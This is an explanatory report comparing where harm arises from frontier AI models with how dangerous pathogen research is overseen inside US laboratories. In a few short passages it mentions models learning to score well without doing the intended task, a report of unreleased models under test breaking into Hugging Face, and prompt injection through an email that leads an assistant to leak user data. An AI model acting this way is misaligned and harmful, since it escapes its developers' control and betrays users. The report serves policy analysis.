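# Where AI risk arises: public deployment compared with laboratory-confined pathogen risk

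## The claim that AI risk arises mainly after release

Governments oversee research on dangerous pathogens mainly inside the laboratory, with rules on which experiments researchers may do, which pathogens they may hold and how they must contain them. This makes sense if the danger also lies in the laboratory, in an accident, a theft or a misjudged experiment. A common claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is that harm arises mainly after a developer releases a model, when millions of people use it, other companies build it into their products and it starts to act for them with little supervision. If that is right, rules modelled on those for pathogen laboratories would apply too early to address most of the harm.

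The dispute is about the locus of risk, meaning the stage at which harm mainly arises.

### What the two kinds of laboratory make

A pathogen laboratory mostly produces knowledge. Its staff grow viruses and bacteria, study how they infect and what stops them, and publish the results. Some of this work is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The worrying kind makes a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread between mammals. The organism itself is supposed to stay in containment (the equipment, rooms and procedures that keep it from the outside world), so any escape means that something has failed.

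An AI developer's main product is a model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images and other data. Most developers build models for use outside the laboratory. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Almost a billion people were already using such systems when the report appeared.

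The contrast has exceptions. Pathogen laboratories send samples to one another and publish methods that others can repeat, and AI developers keep some models private.

### From training to public use

Staff first collect, clean and filter the training data. In pre-training, the developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the model's weights change gradually as it processes billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then makes this raw model useful, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer or answers that a computer can check.

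Pre-release evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, rather than testing only once between training and use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows risk assessment at any point in a model's life, including during development and after deployment.

Meanwhile, the company's own staff may be using the model for real tasks before any customer has seen it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. An internal model may also have fewer restrictions and broader permissions than any released model. They describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can read the company's private code or launch new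 training runs.

Access can then widen in stages. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic opened an early version to its own staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. Outside the company, it gave access to a consortium that included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase along with more than 40 other organisations, so they could protect existing code against such abilities. Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release at the time, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

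Public deployment means making a model available to customers or the general public, as an app, a paid service or a download. A developer can change or switch off an app, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

Integration means building a model into another product, with that product's data, instructions and tools. Developers do this before release. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other parts. Other companies integrate models after release, in ways the developer may never hear about. The right software can turn a model into an agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions with little or no human approval of each step. A customer-service agent might read a complaint, look up the order and issue the refund.

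The usual list of stages comes from standards for systems with fairly clear boundaries between development, testing and use. Agents blur those boundaries, and their behaviour in operation is hard to predict from earlier tests alone, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The phrase "after release" is therefore inexact. Mythos Preview, for example, is hard to classify as released or unreleased because several dozen outside organisations have access to it but the public does not.

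### Three claims under one name

Stated carefully, the claim is that the locus of risk for frontier models lies after public deployment, rather than in research, testing or internal use. People who say this can mean quite different things:

- a claim about frequency: most harmful events occur after release;
- a claim about severity: the worst possible harms arise after release;
- a claim about oversight: rules and monitoring can do most good after release.

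The claim about frequency has the most direct evidence. In one breakdown of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, 958 incidents occurred after deployment, 22 occurred before it and 8 fit neither label. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify the same database's reports, also places about 2% before deployment. Because both figures come from the same collection, they are not independent evidence. The pattern is unsurprising, since many of the recorded harms require a system that people can already use. A lawyer, for example, can file a chatbot's invented citations only after the chatbot is released. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) grouped the 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political influence operations, with 25. Another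 19 concerned errors in court filings, news and other formal records.

The ratio is less reliable than its size suggests. Reporting is voluntary, and Atherton warns that clusters in the database partly reflect what its editors chose to research. For example, a run of cases from Kosovo came from a deliberate search of local news. Many entries involve robotaxis or deepfake generators rather than frontier models. The "post-deployment" label also does not quite match the claim about release, because it can include internal deployment. One entry concerns an internal agent at Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees.

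The automatic sorting is a smaller worry. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which all eight models scored above the rate at which two human experts agreed with each other on timing, cause and intent, though the study covered only ten incidents.

The most serious problem is that harms inside companies are harder to see. Customers, journalists and courts notice harm that follows a release, but Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces no such signals. Outsiders would therefore count few harms inside companies even if they were common. Still, a popular product has hundreds of millions of users, while a developer has thousands of employees, so it is very probably true that more harms occur after release, even if the real ratio is lower than forty to one.

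A count of incidents is a poor measure of severity, because it gives a phone call using a cloned voice the same weight as the theft of a model. Lists of possible risks don't settle whether AI risk arises mainly after release either. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects such lists, and by March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of the risks Slattery and colleagues could classify, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it, while the rest span both or have no clear time. These percentages reflect which risks writers thought to list. Slattery and colleagues did not measure likelihood or severity, and they warn that too much attention to the period after deployment may hide threats from development itself.

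The best argument for the oversight claim is that nobody can foresee everything. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that even perfectly designed safety policies will let some serious harms through. They recommend a system for reporting harms that appear in use, and more openness about pre-release testing. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* starts from a similar premise, that dangerous capabilities may emerge only once a model is in use, but concludes that regulation should come first. Both positions are coherent. When a harm spreads faster than a regulator can respond, though, the best time to prevent it is before release, even if it appears only afterwards.

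The claim that AI risk arises mainly after release can be true of how often harm occurs but false of how severe it is. Suppose that in one year criminals use a developer's public chatbot for 999 frauds costing $5,000 each, or about $5 million in all. In the same year, a thief copies the weights of a model the developer has not released and uses it in a cyberattack that costs $1 billion. Then 99.9% of the harmful events involve the public chatbot, but 99.5% of the losses come from the unreleased model.

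The case changes if the weights are not stolen, but published by the developer and downloaded by the attacker. The worst harm then arises after release, so the severity claim is true. But the oversight claim looks false for that model, because the developer cannot take the weights back and its last effective decision was whether to publish them.

### Misuse, accident and misaligned behaviour

Where the risk arises also depends on the kind of harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as through a scam or a cyberattack. An accident is unintended harm that occurs because the system failed or someone relied on it when they should not have. Misaligned behaviour occurs when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It can begin in training, for example when a model learns to get high scores without doing what the scores were meant to reward.

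Misuse usually requires a user with bad intentions, and most such people are outside the company, so it happens mainly after release. Theft is an exception, and so is insider misuse, since an employee with the right permissions could use an internal system to cause harm. Accidents arise from use and increase with the number of people and products that depend on a model. Some broader effects, such as lost jobs, come from widespread adoption almost by definition.

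Misaligned behaviour can occur before public release, because it requires only a running model with access to tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that OpenAI paused access. Pathogen research carries risks of accidents and misuse, but it has no close counterpart to misaligned behaviour, because a virus that evolves in unwelcome ways is still not carrying out a task using methods its maker would have forbidden.

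### Why people compare the two fields

People who think about AI are drawn to pathogen research because governments already restrict scientists in that field before any product exists. In both fields, useful work poses a risk to people who never agreed to it, and outsiders depend heavily on the researchers' own account of that risk.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried to explain what makes the most capable AI models hard to regulate. ChatGPT had been out for less than a year, and they did not think the models then in use posed severe risks to public safety. They were writing about what later models might do, and they separated three problems that much of the debate had treated as one.

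The paper calls one of them the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly, though how often this happens was disputed even then. Nobody can test for every task, and users find more skills after release. For instance, people discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. The paper quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a company has to "deploy it to a million people" before learning some of what a model can do.

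The deployment safety problem is that a developer cannot reliably stop a model in use from causing harm. Users find wordings that get around its restrictions. Attackers can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send them the user's data. Harm also often depends on context that no developer could foresee, since the same paragraph could be used in a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

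The proliferation problem is that models spread. Training a model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one was far cheaper, so many more people could misuse a model than build one. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues added that thieves could take a model before its developer had deployed it.

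Only the deployment safety problem arises entirely after release. Unexpected capabilities and theft can occur before or after it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore called for regulation during development, during deployment and afterwards. But when Kwon and Casper examined American and European rules enacted or proposed in 2025, they found assumptions inherited from product regulation, including that risks emerge from external use. California's and New York's rules do address internal use, but they leave key terms undefined. Meanwhile, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

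By August 2026, the comparison with pathogens had reached the opinion pages. Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, argued in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) that AI developers were showing as little restraint as virologists once had. Borelli presents gain-of-function research as the cause of the COVID-19 pandemic, a contested claim, and says little about how AI and virology laboratories differ. He calls for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, for federal rules on cyber threats to cover systems that companies use only internally, and for some means of pacing development. He does not want to copy the federal ban on funding gain-of-function research.

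Borelli's main evidence, which is harder to dismiss, is that AI has already had its own "lab leaks". Borelli points to July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One such event does little to weaken the claim about frequency, but it shows that a model can harm an outside company before any customer has used it. Pathogen laboratories use containment to prevent this kind of failure.

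## How pathogen research is overseen inside laboratories

Besides containment, the United States relies on several people who can stop a dangerous pathogen experiment before it begins. Most of their authority comes from conditions on federal research funding and from laws against holding certain pathogens without registration. No single agency runs the whole process. In July 2026, the government also banned federal funding for what it calls "dangerous gain-of-function" research.

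### One experiment, from proposal to accident report

Suppose a virologist at an American university studies H5N1, a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people. She wants to test a new antibody treatment on a genetically modified strain. She does not intend to make the virus more dangerous, but viruses mutate, and those that survive the treatment might be resistant to it. She hopes for a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

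The researcher is the first person to judge the risk. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires anyone applying for federal life-sciences funding to decide whether the work is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and to attest to the answer in writing. If the researcher thinks it is or could become so, she and a university committee called the institutional review entity write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The researcher can still redesign or drop the experiment at this stage.

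Researchers applying for a grant judge whether their own projects are dangerous, which gives them an incentive to answer "no". A designated university official must therefore certify the application, and the funding agency must look for dangerous projects that applicants failed to identify. A new national review body may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year.

A separate group, the institutional biosafety committee, considers how to do the work safely. Genetic modification triggers its review. NIH's current guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA (genetic material that someone has recombined or made) at institutions that NIH supports (NIH, 2026). The committee therefore needs to review the virologist's work on a modified strain. The same work on an unmodified strain would fall outside the guidelines, though many universities review such work anyway.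 In August 2026, NIH proposed closing this gap. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a policy that would cover all biohazards while removing "red tape" for low-risk research, with comments due by October 19.

The biosafety committee can refuse approval, demand changes or require stricter containment. It works with four biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH describe in a shared manual:

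- Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Staff work at open benches and wash their hands.
- Level 2 is for microbes such as *Salmonella* that cause disease but pose a moderate hazard. Staff limit access and use ventilated cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets.
- Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Air flows inward, staff enter through two sets of doors, and they handle open samples only inside cabinets.
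- Level 4 is for the most dangerous microbes, such as Ebola virus, which often have no reliable treatment. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into airtight cabinets.

Researchers generally conduct H5N1 experiments at biosafety level 3 with extra precautions, such as showering before they leave the lab. A biosafety level is a judgement only about how to contain the work, so an experiment can be a bad idea even if it meets every level 3 requirement.

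NIH makes that broader judgement when it decides whether to fund the work. If it is seriously considering a project that might become dangerous gain-of-function research, the virologist and her university must supply a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, after which NIH can fund the project, refuse, or insist on a different experiment. If NIH funds it, the university must check at least once a year that she is following the plan. A refusal does not make the experiment illegal, and she could look for another funder.

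The Federal Select Agent Program has more power because it controls who may possess the pathogens it lists as select agents. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it together under a law that Congress passed in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The list includes highly pathogenic bird flu viruses, apart from some weakened strains. To hold a select agent, the university must register and name the agents, the rooms, the planned work and a responsible official. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the law excludes several groups, including fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes. Registration and personal approvals last at most three years. These rules apply no matter who pays for the research, and holding a select agent without registration is a crime.

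Inspectors from the programme visit laboratories before registration and renewal, and may arrive without warning. They check rooms, training, security and records of what is in the freezers, and the programme can suspend or revoke a registration. These records can miss a theft, because someone could take a trace from a vial and grow more elsewhere, leaving the number of vials unchanged.

If a vial disappears or a worker's protective equipment fails, the laboratory must tell the Select Agent Program immediately and send a written report within seven days. It must report a lost vial even if someone later finds it. NIH's current guidelines give institutions thirty days to report most significant problems but require them to report even a possible exposure at biosafety level 3 or 4 immediately. Under the July 2026 policy, a virologist must stop work immediately, even without an accident, if her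 virus seems to have become dangerous in one of the ways the policy describes. She must also inform her university and NIH within 24 hours.

### What the 2026 policy replaced

American rules on gain-of-function research have changed repeatedly since 2014, when the Obama administration paused funding for some work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The first Trump administration let that funding resume in 2017, with a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services reviewing the riskiest experiments (Reason, 2025). In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy on "dual-use research of concern" (research whose results could also do serious harm) and on pathogens altered in ways that might cause a pandemic.

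The 2024 policy had little time to take effect. NIH had planned to ask for the new paperwork from holders of active grants whose reports were due on or after May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy. NIH withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 rules, according to its *Implementation Update*, and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service (2025) could not tell whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 one would have covered, and the replacement came more than ten months after the 120-day deadline.

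The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, and the administration published it on July 28. It replaces the 2024 policy and the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules, but the Select Agent Program's regulations stay in force.

A project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it passes a two-part test. The research must seek or achieve at least one of the outcomes below, or carry a "substantial risk" of achieving one:

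- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules;
- weakening helpful immune responses to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
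- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a large loss to agriculture. Federal agencies may not fund work that meets both conditions. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move away from frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens. The advantage is that the policy can cover viruses that have not yet been discovered.

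The policy has a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after the national body has reviewed it. The virologist's project falls into this category if experts see a non-trivial chance that the virus will become resistant to the antibody. If they see a "substantial risk", the project is banned. The lower threshold excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial", so two careful committees could reach opposite decisions on the same proposal.

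A footnote in the policy calls for weighing research's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against its possible harm. But the required plan for reducing risk must change the experiment so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. By the policy's definition, it is not a plan for carrying out even "potential" research of this kind, although agencies may fund such potential research after review. A good argument about benefits might help keep a project out of the banned category, but the policy has no procedure for exempting a project already in it.

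The review body is to include experts in fields ranging from microbiology and medicine to cybersecurity and law enforcement. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, though the funding agencies set it up and government officials may sit on it. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations. In a public health emergency, or for research critical to national security, it can expedite a review and complete it in 30 days.

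Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding immediately and be barred from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That word comes from the False Claims Act, under which people who knowingly deceive the government to obtain money may owe three times its losses. Failing to recognise and report unexpected dangerous gain-of-function research can lead to the same loss of funding, even if it was an honest mistake.

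The policy also bars funding for life-sciences research in "countries of concern" and for work outside the United States by institutions or individuals that officials put on a similar list. Other research abroad must meet American safety standards.

### Waiting for the details

Much of this oversight depends on guidance that the policy left agencies to write. It gave them until October 18, 2026 to create the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to research institutions. A different passage gives each agency 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to issue its implementation guidance. Universities have the same deadline to set up their new committees.

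It is unclear whether any agency met the November deadline, and no such guidance was easy to find in early December. NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had flagged under the 2025 order would stay paused until both the guidance and the review body were in place. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis.

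### Objections from both sides

Microbiologists mainly object that the ban could stop research that protects people. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a statement from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) that the categories are broad enough to impede the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

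Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has argued for stricter controls for years, but he also has doubts about the policy. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he describes ways of implementing it that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording supports him, because an agency could read "substantial risk" narrowly enough to approve almost any experiment unless the applicant openly intends a dangerous result, or broadly enough to ban routine work on drug resistance.

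The U.S. government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to do at all. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director says the first explicit ban on such experiments fulfils a promise to make oversight strong and transparent. ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, argues in its summary of the policy that a "single, clear standard" will replace several complex and subjective ones, and that outside review will restore public trust. The policy expressly permits developing essential medical products, and officials say they do not intend to impede basic research. Critics of the earlier rules, including Reason, argue that those rules never really restricted the most dangerous experiments.

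The argument for banning a few extreme experiments is strong, since one mistake could harm people all over the world. The claim that the rules are clear is much weaker. Gronvall may be wrong about the motive but right about the effect, because a university that could lose its funding when a scientist fails to recognise a forbidden result has good reason to discourage any research close to what is forbidden. The paused tuberculosis projects suggest that the definition already covers much more than pandemic viruses. Tuberculosis usually spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, although drug-resistant strains are a serious problem and studying them may be what brings a project under the rules.

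### Why control at the laboratory is workable

Despite its gaps, this system gives officials a realistic chance of stopping an experiment. They can do so because pathogen research has several features the rules depend on, and AI shares only some of them.

The most dangerous pathogen work happens in few places. Fewer than 250 organisations held select agent registrations in the early 2020s, so inspectors could visit them all. Frontier AI development is also concentrated because it is expensive, which is partly why some people have proposed similar registration for AI developers. But the finished models have too many users for inspectors to visit.

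Because a pathogen is a physical thing, staff can lock it in a freezer, filter the air around it and destroy the stock. A model's weights are a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. However, an escaped virus reproduces without anyone's help, while stolen weights need someone to run them on suitable computers. Biology also increasingly involves information that can be copied, since researchers can build some viruses from a published genetic sequence.

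Under the 2026 policy, the main restrictions still begin when a proposal includes plans to make a new pathogen. Researchers may design one with software without breaking the funding ban, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor the use of AI in biology rather than refuse to fund it.

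Officials know who the investigators are because grant applications name the key staff and the FBI can check everyone with access to a select agent. An AI developer could vet the employees who handle its model's weights in much the same way. Vetting the public would be far harder and would reveal little about what most people later do with a general-purpose model.

A pathogen experiment has a purpose and a method, so a committee can read the plan and consider what might go wrong before work begins. Researchers must keep reassessing their work and report changes because surprises still occur, but reviewers can compare the results with the plan. AI developers can write a similar plan for a training run or a safety test, but no equivalent exists for a released model, because its users and the companies that integrate it decide what it will do.

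### When the money is private

Oversight also relies on the government funding the research. Universities that depend on federal grants have a strong reason to avoid losing them, and this affects some work that other funders support. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the 2024 policy gave the government no direct control over privately funded research but called on institutions with any federal life-sciences money to apply similar oversight to all such work. One expert they interviewed thought this would effectively limit private projects, because NIH supports research in so many places.

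The 2026 policy keeps that indirect approach. A university with federal funding must look for dangerous gain-of-function research that others are paying for and report it to its main federal funder every year, but the policy only encourages the university to prevent and stop such work. The government "strongly" encourages institutions with no federal money to adopt equivalent procedures and warns that failure to do so may count against them if they later seek federal funding or contracts.

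A private company can therefore do research that the government refuses to fund, if its pathogen is not a select agent and no other law forbids the work. Workplace safety rules still apply, and a few cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, require private laboratories to follow NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering. The U.S. Government policy states in its first footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation, and assigns an interagency working group to explore the options.

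Conditions on research grants do not cover privately funded work. This gap is small in pathogen research, which is largely publicly funded. Private companies, however, develop most frontier AI models with their own and their investors' money, so grant conditions would miss most of the work they were meant to control. Select agent registration is a closer precedent for AI because it applies regardless of who funds the work, but it works by limiting possession to a small number of approved people.

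## How laboratory accidents cause outbreaks, and how likely they are

For a laboratory accident to become a pandemic, a pathogen has to infect a worker or leave the building, and then spread faster than health officials can contain it. Analysts estimate the danger by giving each step a number and multiplying:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of an infection or escape × chance that it then starts sustained spread × deaths if it does

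A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year. "Expected deaths" is the average number of deaths over many possible years. In almost all of those years nobody outside the laboratory dies, but in a very few a pandemic kills millions.

### An estimate for bird flu research

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) contains this calculation for experiments that make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The government had just paused funding for such experiments. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who later doubted that agencies would apply the 2026 policy consistently, and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist, wanted the pause to last until someone had assessed the risk properly. They offered their own figures as an illustration.

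The first number comes from accident reports by American laboratories registered to hold select agents. Between 2004 and 2010, these laboratories reported four infections at biosafety level 3 over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. The true rate at level 3 was probably higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years also include work at levels 2 and 4.

The second number came from models. One simulation gave a 10% to 20% chance that a worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start an uncontrolled outbreak, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by the wider range gives 0.01% to roughly 0.1%, so a laboratory doing this work would start a pandemic about once every 1,000 to 10,000 years.

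For the third number, Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion people. They assumed that the virus would kill between 1% of those infected, if it had become much weaker, and 60%, close to the death rate among known human cases of H5N1. A pandemic would then kill between 17 million and 1.6 billion people. (The article as first printed gives 2 million as the lower figure, which does not follow from its inputs.) The expected toll is roughly 1,700 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Most of that range comes from the death rate, which varies by a factor of 60.

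A second set of records suggested a higher risk. The level 3 laboratories of one NIH institute had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work by one person. At that rate, a laboratory with several full-time staff would have an infection far more often than once in 500 years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their result might be too high. Most laboratories doing this work take precautions beyond level 3, for example, and a virus that spreads between laboratory animals may not spread between people. But the result could also be too low if the work moved to countries with weaker safety standards.

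### A reply 40 million times lower

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had made an H5N1 strain that spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), objected that average accident rates ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. None of the infections reported between 2004 and 2010 involved a virus, so he started with a rate below one infection per 70,000 person-years. He then reduced it in three steps:

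- by a factor of 10 for airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs, a figure he openly assumed;
- by 65% because his staff were vaccinated against the virus;
- by 80% because they would take antiviral drugs after any possible exposure.

This left one infection per 10 million person-years, or one per million years for a laboratory with ten workers.

Fouchier also lowered the estimated chance of onward spread, which ranged from 5% to 60%. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would limit that worker to at most one contact instead of about 100, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk "negligible".

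| Per laboratory-year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected | 0.2% | under 0.0001% | 2,000-fold |
| That infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Both happen | 0.01% to 0.1% | under 1 in 33 billion | about 40 million-fold |

The estimates therefore differ mainly in the chance of spread, and nearly all of that difference comes from the two factors of 100. Without them, Fouchier's figure would fall from 33 billion years to 3.3 million.

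In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factors of 10 and 100 unsupported by data. They estimated that vaccination and prompt treatment would make a worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, if the drugs worked against the altered virus and someone noticed the infection in time. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice, since many workers in the original accident reports already had vaccines and drugs.

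Their statistical objection is that zero infections in 2,044 years does not show that the yearly rate is much below the 0.2% Fouchier was disputing. When no infections occur in a given number of years, the usual 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is three divided by that number, which here is about 0.15%. The proper limit would be higher, because only some of those years involved viruses at level 3.

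The most damaging objection is that the safeguards can fail together. Treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, neither measure helps in those cases, and the overall chance of spread cannot fall much below a tenth of the original range, which is 0.5% to 6%, unless vaccination lowers it further. That is about 2,000 times Fouchier's figure. People may also be exposed in a building that lacks the safeguards. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff sent out material that they wrongly believed to be harmless or uncontaminated, and the people who received it had no reason to take special precautions.

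If the altered virus would spread poorly between people, as Fouchier's argument about ferrets suggests, his experiment is less dangerous but also less useful for identifying which natural viruses might cause a human pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that he had earlier described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

His comparison with nature was a better argument. Flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the previous century, which implies a chance of nearly 30% in any decade. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, ten laboratories would have a 1% to 10% chance of starting one in a decade. So nature is the more likely source even if the critics are right, although at the upper end of that range the laboratories would add substantially to the danger.

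Fouchier's laboratory was plausibly much safer than average, but the figure of 33 billion years isn't credible because it requires several safeguards to work almost perfectly and independently of one another. *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* (Klotz, 2015) also challenged the calculation, and Fouchier answered that such criticisms were no reason to restrict the research.

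### What has escaped

The SARS virus provides the clearest modern cases, because it escaped from laboratories in three places within a year of the 2003 epidemic. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened. In Singapore, in August 2003, a graduate student caught SARS while working with West Nile virus samples that also contained SARS virus. Officials traced 84 contacts and found no further cases. That December, a military scientist in Taiwan failed to disinfect a spill properly before flying to a conference. He fell ill, but nobody else did.

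The third escape was more serious. Four people caught SARS at one institute in Beijing in early 2004, and one of them, a graduate student who did not work with the virus, travelled home by train while ill. Her mother cared for her, caught the disease and died. The student also infected a nurse, who passed it to five more people. In all, eleven people fell ill and officials quarantined 747.

One of the six laboratory infections in the three places therefore spread further. That is consistent with a range of 5% to 60%, but six cases are a tiny sample, and the range describes uncontrolled spread, which none of the six caused. SARS infections also almost always caused symptoms, which made cases easier to find.

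In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, after workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines then ran for several hours. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true toll is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Most patients lived or worked within 4 kilometres of the plant. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only in 1992.

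In 2019, a factory making animal vaccines in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried *Brucella* bacteria over the surrounding area. Brucellosis causes a long, debilitating fever but rarely kills. By the end of November 2020, the city had tested 68,571 people and found 10,528 infections, with no reported deaths.

Anthrax and brucellosis do not normally spread from person to person, so the formula for pandemics fits these accidents poorly. The number of victims depended on how much material escaped and how many people breathed it in. Both sites were production plants, which handled far more material than a typical research laboratory.

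### The disputed flu of 1977

An H1N1 flu virus that had disappeared in 1957 returned in China and the Soviet Union in 1977, then spread around the world. Most of those who fell ill were too young to have been exposed to it before. Someone had most likely kept the virus in a freezer, because its genes were almost identical to those of strains from around 1950, which is very hard to explain if it had been circulating and mutating for 27 years.

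How the 1977 H1N1 strain got out is less clear. Pielke writes in *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate* that the World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory leak in January 1978 and suggested chickens as a possible source a year later. In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) judged that the epidemic was probably not natural. They considered deliberate release as one possible explanation because the Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme at the time.

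Newer genetic evidence favours a laboratory strain, possibly from a failed vaccine trial, according to UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation* (2026). Gronvall told Zimmer (2026) that it looked like an attempt at a weakened vaccine that had "failed spectacularly". James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist, was more cautious because samples capture only part of a virus's evolution.

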